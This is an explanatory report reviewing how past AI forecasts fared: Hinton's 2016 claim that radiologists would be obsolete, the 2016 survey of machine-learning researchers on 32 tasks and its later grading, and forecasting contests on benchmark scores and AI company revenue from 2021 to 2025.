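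The second edition, in 2026, tested 16 models on 200 cases. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the main score also counts confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who confidently gets 60 of 100 cases right and 40 wrong therefore gets a third of the points of one who confidently gets 60 right and answers "I don't know" to the rest. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

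The radiologists' low score indicates that the cases were hard, so the test is weak evidence of how AI performs on routine work. For that work, a Spanish radiologist told Xataka in *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI reads emergency chest and bone X-rays about as well as a general radiologist but less well than a specialist in the area. So Hinton was right about some common findings but wrong about the full range of scans, though the gap between AI and radiologists is much smaller in 2026 than it was a year earlier.

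### What hospitals use

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Across all of medicine, the agency authorised an average of fewer than two AI devices a year from 1995 to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026).

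Authorisation is weak evidence that a device is useful. Nearly all the makers took a route that requires them only to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Researchers looked for studies of 1,357 devices authorised this way and found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

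There is little good data on how much radiologists use AI. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* put the American share at roughly half in 2026, though the later figure may repeat the earlier one. Both figures count individual radiologists, including any who run one tool on one kind of scan, so they don't measure how many departments use AI or for what share of their scans. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started to pilot or deploy AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

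Even wide use would not prove that the tools help, as an earlier generation of mammography software showed. The FDA approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra per mammogram for using it. By 2010, they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. By then, a study of 43 clinics had found that the seven that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

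Part of the trouble was how doctors reacted to the software. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt was clear. The software was much cruder than today's, but a good reader can still do worse with a good program than alone.

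Some current tools appear to save time. A Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped develop one for kidney images says it saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). The co-founder of Rad AI, whose software drafts the conclusions of reports, claims it saves nearly an hour per shift. Both are describing their own products. Together with MASAI, these accounts make it likely that AI is practically useful for particular tasks in radiology.

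### Why hospitals still want radiologists

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist cited in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026, employers had 7,469 open postings for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. In 2025, average pay rose 9% to $571,000, and training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

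Demand would have risen without AI because Americans have got older and more of them have health insurance, so these numbers don't show that AI created jobs. But whatever labour AI saved was too little to offset that growth.

One reason is that most tools do one task on one kind of image. A program that detects lung nodules saves little time if the radiologist must still check the ribs, the heart and everything else in the scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans. Tools may be starting to cover more tasks. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) included chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

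Radiologists also do much besides reading images. A study at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. When AI makes reading faster, hospitals may also order more scans, and each scan adds some of this other work.

If radiologists spend a share *r* of their time reading scans and AI removes a share *f* of that reading time, each scan takes a fraction 1 − *rf* of the time it used to, assuming their other work grows in step with the number of scans. To keep the same radiologists busy, the number of scans must then rise by a fraction 1/(1 − *rf*) − 1.

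| Share of time spent reading | Extra scans needed if AI halves reading time | Extra scans needed if AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% | 56% |
| 60% | 43% | 150% |
| 90% | 82% | 900% |

Growth on the scale of the first row has happened before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, the switch raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and no radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa. Reports came back in about half the time, so doctors ordered scans whose results would once have arrived too late to help. Economists call demand elastic when it rises a lot as the price falls, and the price here was partly the waiting time.

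The last row of the table is very different. A reader commenting on Mousa's essay objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans. No plausible growth in scans would keep all of them employed if AI took over the reading. Whether automating a task reduces demand for an occupation depends on how much of the job the task makes up and how much more of the service people want.

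AI can also create work. The Spanish radiologist complained that software tends to flag nipples on chest X-rays as possible tumours, and that these false alarms can lead to more tests.

### Rules, insurers and liability

Laws and contracts also keep a doctor in the process. Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor, and the maker must show that the software will reject images it cannot handle. European law also requires a human to supervise diagnostic AI.

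Malpractice insurers are another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and a fault in one program could harm patients in many hospitals at once. Many policies now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports might therefore have to pay malpractice claims itself.

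Some hospital managers think these rules are the main protection for radiologists' jobs. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," said Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals. If he is right, Hinton's forecast was more accurate than it looks. A commenter on the forum page *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* read the forecast as a claim that, legal requirements aside, deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026.

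The forecast fails even on that generous interpretation. Katz's case is strongest for screening mammograms, where radiologists answer one question about a standard image. Nobody has shown that software can take over the whole mix of scans a hospital handles, and the best general-purpose models still make too many confident mistakes. The rules probably explain why hospitals haven't automated more of the simplest readings, but not why hospitals wanted more radiologists than before.

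### Hinton's own correction

In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This fairly describes his prediction but not his advice, because in 2016 he had also said there were "plenty of radiologists already", which is a claim about how many the world would need.

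He went further in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had overlooked how elastic healthcare is and had known too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent all his time interpreting scans. Hinton had treated the whole profession as belonging in the last row of the table above.

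Hinton now calls himself "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He may well be right, given how quickly general-purpose models have improved. But he no longer gives a date, so nobody can grade the new forecast as they could the old one. He also said that regulators had approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans, but the FDA's list has more than ten times as many.

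### The cost of taking the advice

If American programmes had stopped admitting radiology trainees in 2017, the first missing group would have qualified in 2022, after five years of training, and five groups would be missing by the end of 2026. At the 2025 intake of about 1,200, that is about 6,000 radiologists, or slightly fewer because earlier intakes were smaller. Employers were already trying to fill roughly 7,500 posts without that loss.

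The shortage would also have kept growing after the mistake became clear. If the programmes had reopened in 2027, nobody would have qualified until 2032, and by then ten groups of trainees, or about 12,000 radiologists, would have been missing. Patients would have waited longer for diagnoses, and the remaining radiologists, whose caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, would have had even more images to read. Europe would have had the same problem if it had followed the advice. Breast-screening programmes there already lack radiologists, and new guidelines recommend screening more age groups, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

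If Hinton had been right, continuing to train radiologists would also have done harm, because thousands of doctors would have spent years on a specialty with few jobs and then had to retrain. But programmes can cut their intake as soon as hospitals start hiring fewer radiologists, whereas replacing a cohort that was never trained takes at least five years. Even someone who gave Hinton's forecast a 50% chance in 2016 therefore had good reason to keep the programmes open and watch what hospitals did.

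Medical schools did not follow the advice, though it may have discouraged some students. A Texas radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about this. Radiology remains one of the most competitive specialties, so any lasting effect on applications was probably small.

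## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, ten years later

In May and June 2016, the year of Hinton's forecast, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and four co-authors collected forecasts with dates from several hundred other experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted all 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 replied.

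Most of the survey's forecasts that can now be checked are about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a good history essay for school. Each researcher answered questions about four of them, chosen at random. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so the answers don't show when researchers expected AI to be useful in practice.

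Between 24 and about 50 researchers considered each task, and only about half of them gave their forecasts as years. A typical median in years therefore comes from between 12 and 25 people, though commentators speak of the 352 experts.

### The score after six and a half years

Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities graded the answers in February 2023, using the medians in years (Levermore 2023). Because the definition of feasible allows a laboratory a year to build the system, he took the researchers' probability that each task would be feasible 5.5 years after the survey and checked whether an AI system had publicly done the task by a year after that. He judged that AI systems had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

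| Chance the researchers gave | Tasks | Ruled met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The resulting Brier score, the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, was 0.21. Levermore rounded every probability to 10%, 50% or 90%, so a task in the second row received a penalty of 0.81 if it happened and 0.01 if it didn't. The six successes in that row account for about 70% of the total penalty, and five of them involve language or code.

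He also calculated how the researchers would have scored with different dates. If every date had been 1.5 times as far away, the score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures). If the time to every date had been divided by 1.5, it would have been 0.29. Applying his stated rounding to his own table gives lower scores, about 0.24 and 0.25, but the researchers' actual dates do best either way. He concluded that they had done "a fairly good job".

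The researchers came close on the total number of tasks, but they would have scored about as well by giving every task, from laundry to poker, the same probability. If a forecaster gives every task probability *c*, and a share *b* of the tasks happens, the Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*b* − *c*)². Ten of the 32 tasks happened, so a forecaster who said 10/32 every time would have scored 0.215, almost exactly what the researchers got. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but using 9/32, the share the researchers expected, gives 0.216.

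Levermore thought his rounding had been unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference. Reading each probability off a straight line between the stated points gives the researchers a score of 0.216.

As further evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first, he randomly reassigned the dates among the tasks and got a score of 0.31, much worse than the 0.21 for their real answers. But he did this only once, and the result was worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real answers. The researchers probably had some idea of the order, though 32 tasks are too few to be confident of it.

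Changing the grade on one task is also enough to reverse the comparison with a constant forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander graded the same list in a magazine article, *Through a Glass Darkly*, and agrees with Levermore on every task except the school essay, which Alexander counts as met. With that change, the researchers score 0.24 and the constant forecast scores 0.23, so the researchers do worse.

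Reversing another doubtful ruling would put the researchers ahead, 0.19 to 0.20. The task was to write simple sorting code in Python, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Levermore ruled it met, but models trained on public code have seen the answer many times. Levermore himself was 90% confident that the true number of tasks met was between 7 and 15 out of 32, which is a wide range.

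### A separate check in 2022

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues made an independent and stricter check. Their own survey, run in late 2019, collected forecasts from 296 newly contacted researchers and a smaller group who had also answered in 2016. They changed "feasible" to "achieved and made public" because outsiders can observe a public result.

By one calculation, the 2016 answers implied that AI would accomplish 3.92 tasks by 1 January 2022, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. AI accomplished two of them: the program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. The 2019 answers implied 1.65 tasks, and AI accomplished one. Neither result differs significantly from the forecast, but the 2016 interval was wide enough to include most outcomes.

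Zhang and colleagues' count is much lower than Levermore's, partly because some tasks had not, to their knowledge, been tested. They suspected that AI could already write the essays, answer factual questions and read a passage aloud like a voice actor, but they knew of nobody who had tried recent language models on those exact tasks. ChatGPT came out eleven months after their cut-off date, and anyone could then try several of the tasks themselves.

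The 2016 respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of beating professional testers on "all Atari games" by late 2033. The 2019 respondents gave it an even chance by 2024. They answered only five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, which had played the 57 games in the standard benchmark. Levermore didn't count that result, and the wording partly supports him, because there are hundreds of Atari games.

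### The fifteen tasks due in 2026

Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of exactly ten years, which put their dates in the middle of 2026. If the medians were well calibrated, seven or eight of the fifteen should have been feasible by then. Much of the evidence needed to check this was available by early 2023.

| Task with a ten-year median | Ruling by early 2023 | What makes the ruling hard |
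|---|---|---|
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | Met | How realistic is realistic enough |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | Met | The standard is a typical person, not a professional |
| Write simple Python code | Met, doubtful | Models have seen the answer in training |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Met | Must beat an expert who has internet access |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | Met | "Good answers" is a loose standard |
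| Explain a machine's moves in a game | Met, doubtful | Must work for any game that machines play well |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Disputed | 57 games or hundreds |
| Translate a new language from subtitled films | Not met | Nothing else in the new language is allowed |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | Not met, perhaps untested | An expert listener must be unable to tell |
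| Play a random computer game after ten minutes | Not met | Includes difficult games |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | Not met | Must beat the fastest people, in city streets |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Not met | Any set, with non-specialised robot hardware |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | Not met | Good enough to chart, whether or not it does |
| Compose a song that passes for a new Taylor Swift song | Not met | Experienced listeners must be unable to tell |
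| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | Not met | The system has to run its own experiments |

Levermore and Alexander agree on six successes, and Zhang and colleagues add Atari. So AI had met six or seven of the fifteen more than three years before they were due. One or two more by mid-2026 would match the expected total, and any beyond that would mean the researchers had been too cautious. Reading aloud may have been feasible as early as 2022. It would be surprising if AI had made no progress on nearly all of the remaining eight since then, so the researchers were very probably not too optimistic about this group as a whole.

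A more exact count for 2026 depends on how strictly a grader reads the wording of each task. A robot that outruns a good amateur hasn't completed the running task, which requires beating the fastest people. A chart position would be strong evidence for the Top 40 task, but a song that is good enough can still miss the chart because it lacks promotion or because listeners don't want music from a machine. A task without a public success may be feasible but untried, so counts like Levermore's are closer to minimums than to best guesses, as he points out.

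### Robots and games late, language and mathematics early

Large errors partly cancelled out in the total. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Folding laundry is the clearest case of AI falling behind the forecasts. The researchers' median forecast was that AI would fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee by around the end of 2021, 5.5 years after the survey, and they gave a 90% chance of this by mid-2026. Levermore judged in 2023 that AI could not yet do it, and that autumn another group of researchers still treated it as a task for the decade ahead.

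Telephone banking had a median forecast of six years and the same 90% date, and Levermore also judged it not met. Of the 32 tasks, this one comes closest to measuring practical usefulness. The system had to handle one-off requests, such as ordering a replacement card, as well as human operators do and "without annoying customers more than humans". A system can answer most of a bank's calls correctly and still fail that test if the callers it can't help have trouble reaching a person.

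The researchers' most confident mistake was about Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. They gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years, but it had not done so by early 2023. Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large company had tried, since university teams with modest computing resources usually won the annual competition. The competition's organisers thought the problem was the technology, because deep learning seemed poorly suited to a game that the systems could see only as video. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the researchers may not have been wrong, because they were asked to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to try.

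Mathematics showed the opposite pattern. The median forecast for when AI would match the best students in the Putnam competition, a famously hard university contest, was 35 years, or 2051. Researchers who gave a probability instead gave it only a 5% chance of happening within ten years. Respondents in 2019 gave a date about 29 years earlier than the comparable one from 2016, and the 2022 median was 2027.

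The median forecast in 2016 was that AI would take 50 years to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously. GPT-5.4 Pro has since solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Jared Lichtman, a specialist in that problem, praised the proof for its elegance. One proof doesn't meet that standard, but 2066 now looks much too late. The 2051 forecast for a contest whose problems already have known solutions also looks too late.

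### How the wording changed the answers

The two ways of asking about a task should give matching answers. A researcher who says a task will have an even chance of being feasible in ten years should, if asked instead for the chance that it will be feasible within ten years, say 50%. Different people answered the two versions, so the answers from one random half of the sample can be compared with those from the other half.

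For the Top 40 song, respondents asked for a number of years gave a median of ten, while those asked for a probability gave only a 27.5% chance within ten years. AI Impacts describes asking for a probability as consistently producing later forecasts, but this did not hold for every task. Among the fifteen tasks with a ten-year median, the probability given for ten years was below 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

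Over the whole list, the researchers' ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 of the 32 tasks by 2026, while linear interpolation between their answers in years gives about 18. By early 2023 the graders had between them accepted 12, including the disputed essay and Atari tasks. AI had therefore almost reached the total implied by the probabilities three years early, but was still six tasks short of the total implied by the years. The probabilities can be used to argue that the researchers were cautious, but the answers in years make a much better case that they were optimistic.

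Asking for years instead of probabilities changed the answers more for distant events. The survey also covered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to have an even chance of arriving, their median answer was 40. When they were asked how likely it was to arrive within 40 years, the median was 30%. The forecast for an even chance of automating truck drivers was ten years with both versions of the question, but for surgeons it was 30 years with one and 50 with the other.

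Asking about jobs instead of tasks moved the date even more. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation within 122 years. The second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation is made of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. The researchers who were asked about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made them think of obstacles that the general question didn't bring to mind.

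Later surveys found the same thing. In 2019, researchers asked for years gave dates 57% nearer than those asked for probabilities. In 2023, the median forecast for machines that could do every task was 17 years away with one version of the question and 34 years away with the other.

Nobody knows which version is more accurate. The survey teams usually average the two, which is sensible but doesn't remove the problem. Sarma and colleagues list these wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. That fits the pattern, since people with a worked-out forecast should give the same answer however the question is worded.

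### Future dates for finished tasks

The strongest evidence against the 2016 forecasts came from repeating the survey. Grace sent out the same questions in summer 2022, and 738 researchers answered, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 45 of them had also taken part in 2016. The new survey kept all the old tasks, including those AI had already done.

Pluribus beat elite poker players in 2019, but the median 2022 forecast for the poker task was 2027. Alexander judged that AI had sorted images into unfamiliar classes and written the Python code in 2021, while the 2022 respondents expected both in 2025. He counts nine tasks that AI had done by early 2023. All nine were done before the median 2022 forecast, and the respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

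One defence is that these were trick questions. A researcher asked how many years poker will take may reasonably assume the task is something harder than what Pluribus did. A few respondents answered zero, but most people would hesitate to do so.

Alexander tests this defence with five tasks that ChatGPT was the first to do, about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had publicly done them when the researchers answered, so these were not trick questions, yet the median forecasts were still between four and ten years. Under the survey's own definition, the tasks were already feasible, because a leading laboratory was three months from releasing a system that could do them. The correct answer was therefore zero years, which makes the error even larger.

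He suspects that whenever someone asks, researchers express difficulty as a number of years: about three for an easy task, five to ten for a moderately hard one and fifty for a very hard one. If this habit fully explained their forecasts, every date should have moved back by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas the dates should not have moved at all if the researchers had held steady forecasts and learned nothing new. The median date moved back by three years, halfway between these two predictions.

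This makes the 2016 result look partly lucky. People who habitually say "five to ten years" about moderately hard tasks will forecast well if the tasks happen to take that long, and poorly when they, or people like them, give the same answer again in 2022. This isn't proof, because nearly all of the 2022 respondents were new, and AI research had grown so much that a specialist in image recognition might well not have heard about the state of computer poker. Not knowing what has already happened is different from being unable to forecast, although it is hard to see how anyone could forecast well without that knowledge.

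### What researchers expected in 2023

The researchers' long-range forecasts changed abruptly a year after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people drawn from six publication venues instead of two. The combined date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, after moving by one year between 2016 and 2022.

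The wider sample probably doesn't explain the change, because respondents who had published at the two original conferences held very similar views to the rest. More likely, being able to use a product themselves persuaded researchers in a way that years of published results had not.

Forecasts for the 32 original tasks moved less, by one year on average. Twenty-one dates became earlier and eleven became later. The team again kept every old task whether or not AI had done it, so these averages still include future dates for tasks AI had already done. The larger sample fixed one weakness of the 2016 survey by providing around 250 estimates for each task.

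The 2023 survey also added seven tasks, several of them closer to paid work. Respondents collectively gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same chance that it could download and fine-tune a large language model without help. They gave the same odds that it could produce a song listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new work, which the 2016 respondents had expected in 2026.

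The researchers expected other tasks to take AI much longer: 12 years to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper, 17 to install the wiring in a new house and 19 to research and write such a paper. If the errors of 2016 recur, the forecasts for the two paper tasks are more likely to be too late than the forecast for the wiring.

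## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores and revenue, 2021 to 2026

The 2016 survey asked researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and graders still disagree about whether some of the forecasts were right. Organisers of later contests made grading easier by asking for numbers, such as the best score any AI system would have on a specific benchmark by a specific date. Some also asked about AI companies' revenue, which is better evidence than benchmark scores of whether people find the systems useful.

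### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting AI's best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school pupils, where the best score at the time was about 7%. The combined forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but the best score by then was about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the forecast was about 57% and the best score was about 68%.

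The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was much broader. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, or experts in a field such as AI or climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the average probability each group assigned to each of four AI results.

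| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are scored as four yes-or-no events, the experts' probabilities have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. There are only four results, and they share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Still, both groups were far too cautious, the superforecasters more so.

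The experts' smaller error may reflect high expectations for their own field rather than a better understanding of AI. Such expectations make forecasts more accurate when the field moves fast. In climate technology, the tournament's experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters, but there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 for the superforecasters, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

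Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't outperform the trend rule either.

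### Five benchmarks in 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey on how AI would progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain as a share of the actual gain |
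|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning engineering, where an expert's solution scores 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real problems in Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench: problems from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
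| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. Two of the five were almost exactly right, and one was too high.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it solved about 24% of the problems, up from the previous record of 2%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish. On FrontierMath, the median answer before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. The survey's 40% therefore combined two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. The second group may have relied too much on OpenAI's own figure. The outcome in the table comes from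 Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%.

The median forecast for the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the record reached only 81%. It had stood at 71.7%, set by o3, and some respondents argued that scores usually climb quickly once they reach that stage. They also knew that AI companies worked hard to do well on this benchmark. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and was slightly puzzled that the record had not risen further. However, the models Epoch had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required a single model to do better than all of them combined. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI 2027, a scenario with specific dates that the project published in 2025, was also too optimistic about this benchmark.

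The respondents underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Many expected companies to withhold high scores, because strong results in hacking competitions might attract attention from regulators. But Anthropic published the top result, 32 of 39 problems solved. The starting score may also have been out of date. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) mentions a US government evaluation that the organisers hadn't known about during the survey.

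Even these numerical questions had some measurement problems. The RE-Bench outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the outcome was measured on a partly different test from the one the forecasters had considered. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

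The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as guessing 50% each time. The largest error was on the third question, where forecasters doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, which is a risk with any question about a company's own ratings.

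### The revenue miss

Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it can be much larger than what a growing company earns during the year. If the three companies' annualized revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion over 2025, they would have earned only about $15 billion that year. A respondent who mistakenly thought the question was about revenue for the whole year could therefore have answered $16 billion and been close to that total.

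Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting who came third in the survey, misread the question this way, as she explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. But she had reached her answer of $17 billion by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was annualized, so the misreading made no difference. Other respondents probably did much the same. Of 33 written explanations that Epoch AI read, nine explicitly mentioned annualized revenue, and only two clearly meant the full year. The other 22 were too vague to tell.

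A better excuse for the low forecasts is that the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. It put revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. If they had applied the same multiple to the December total, the median would have been $21.8 billion, still $8.6 billion too low.

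The remaining error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold. Revenue ended up at 1.9 times the forecast. The stale figure accounts for a factor of 1.36 and the growth error for a factor of 1.40, so each explains about half of the miss. Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to the growth error. It notes that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

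The respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. The organisers invited them to give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, close to the intended 80%, but only 58% did on revenue. A little over a third of respondents gave a usable range, so these figures describe the more diligent ones.

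Forecasters made the opposite mistake about public opinion. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had worse data to extrapolate from for such questions than for benchmarks. This seems right, since benchmarks have a published history of scores, while private companies' revenue often has to be pieced together from press reports.

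### Whether the optimists did better

The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the combined forecast of the researchers surveyed in 2023 was 2047. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

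People who expected these machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score on the five benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for the later group. That gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project says that respondents were about right on benchmarks and gave a median of 2030 for human-level AI. It says this "naively" suggests that the world is on track for 2030. The caution is justified, because respondents who gave later dates for human-level AI predicted the benchmark scores just as well.

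Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, if one thinks the scores mean less. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Similarly, participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

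Some committed optimists did very well individually. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th out of 413 on the leaderboard, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. However, these are only the staff who agreed to be named, so their results may not be typical of the project's staff.

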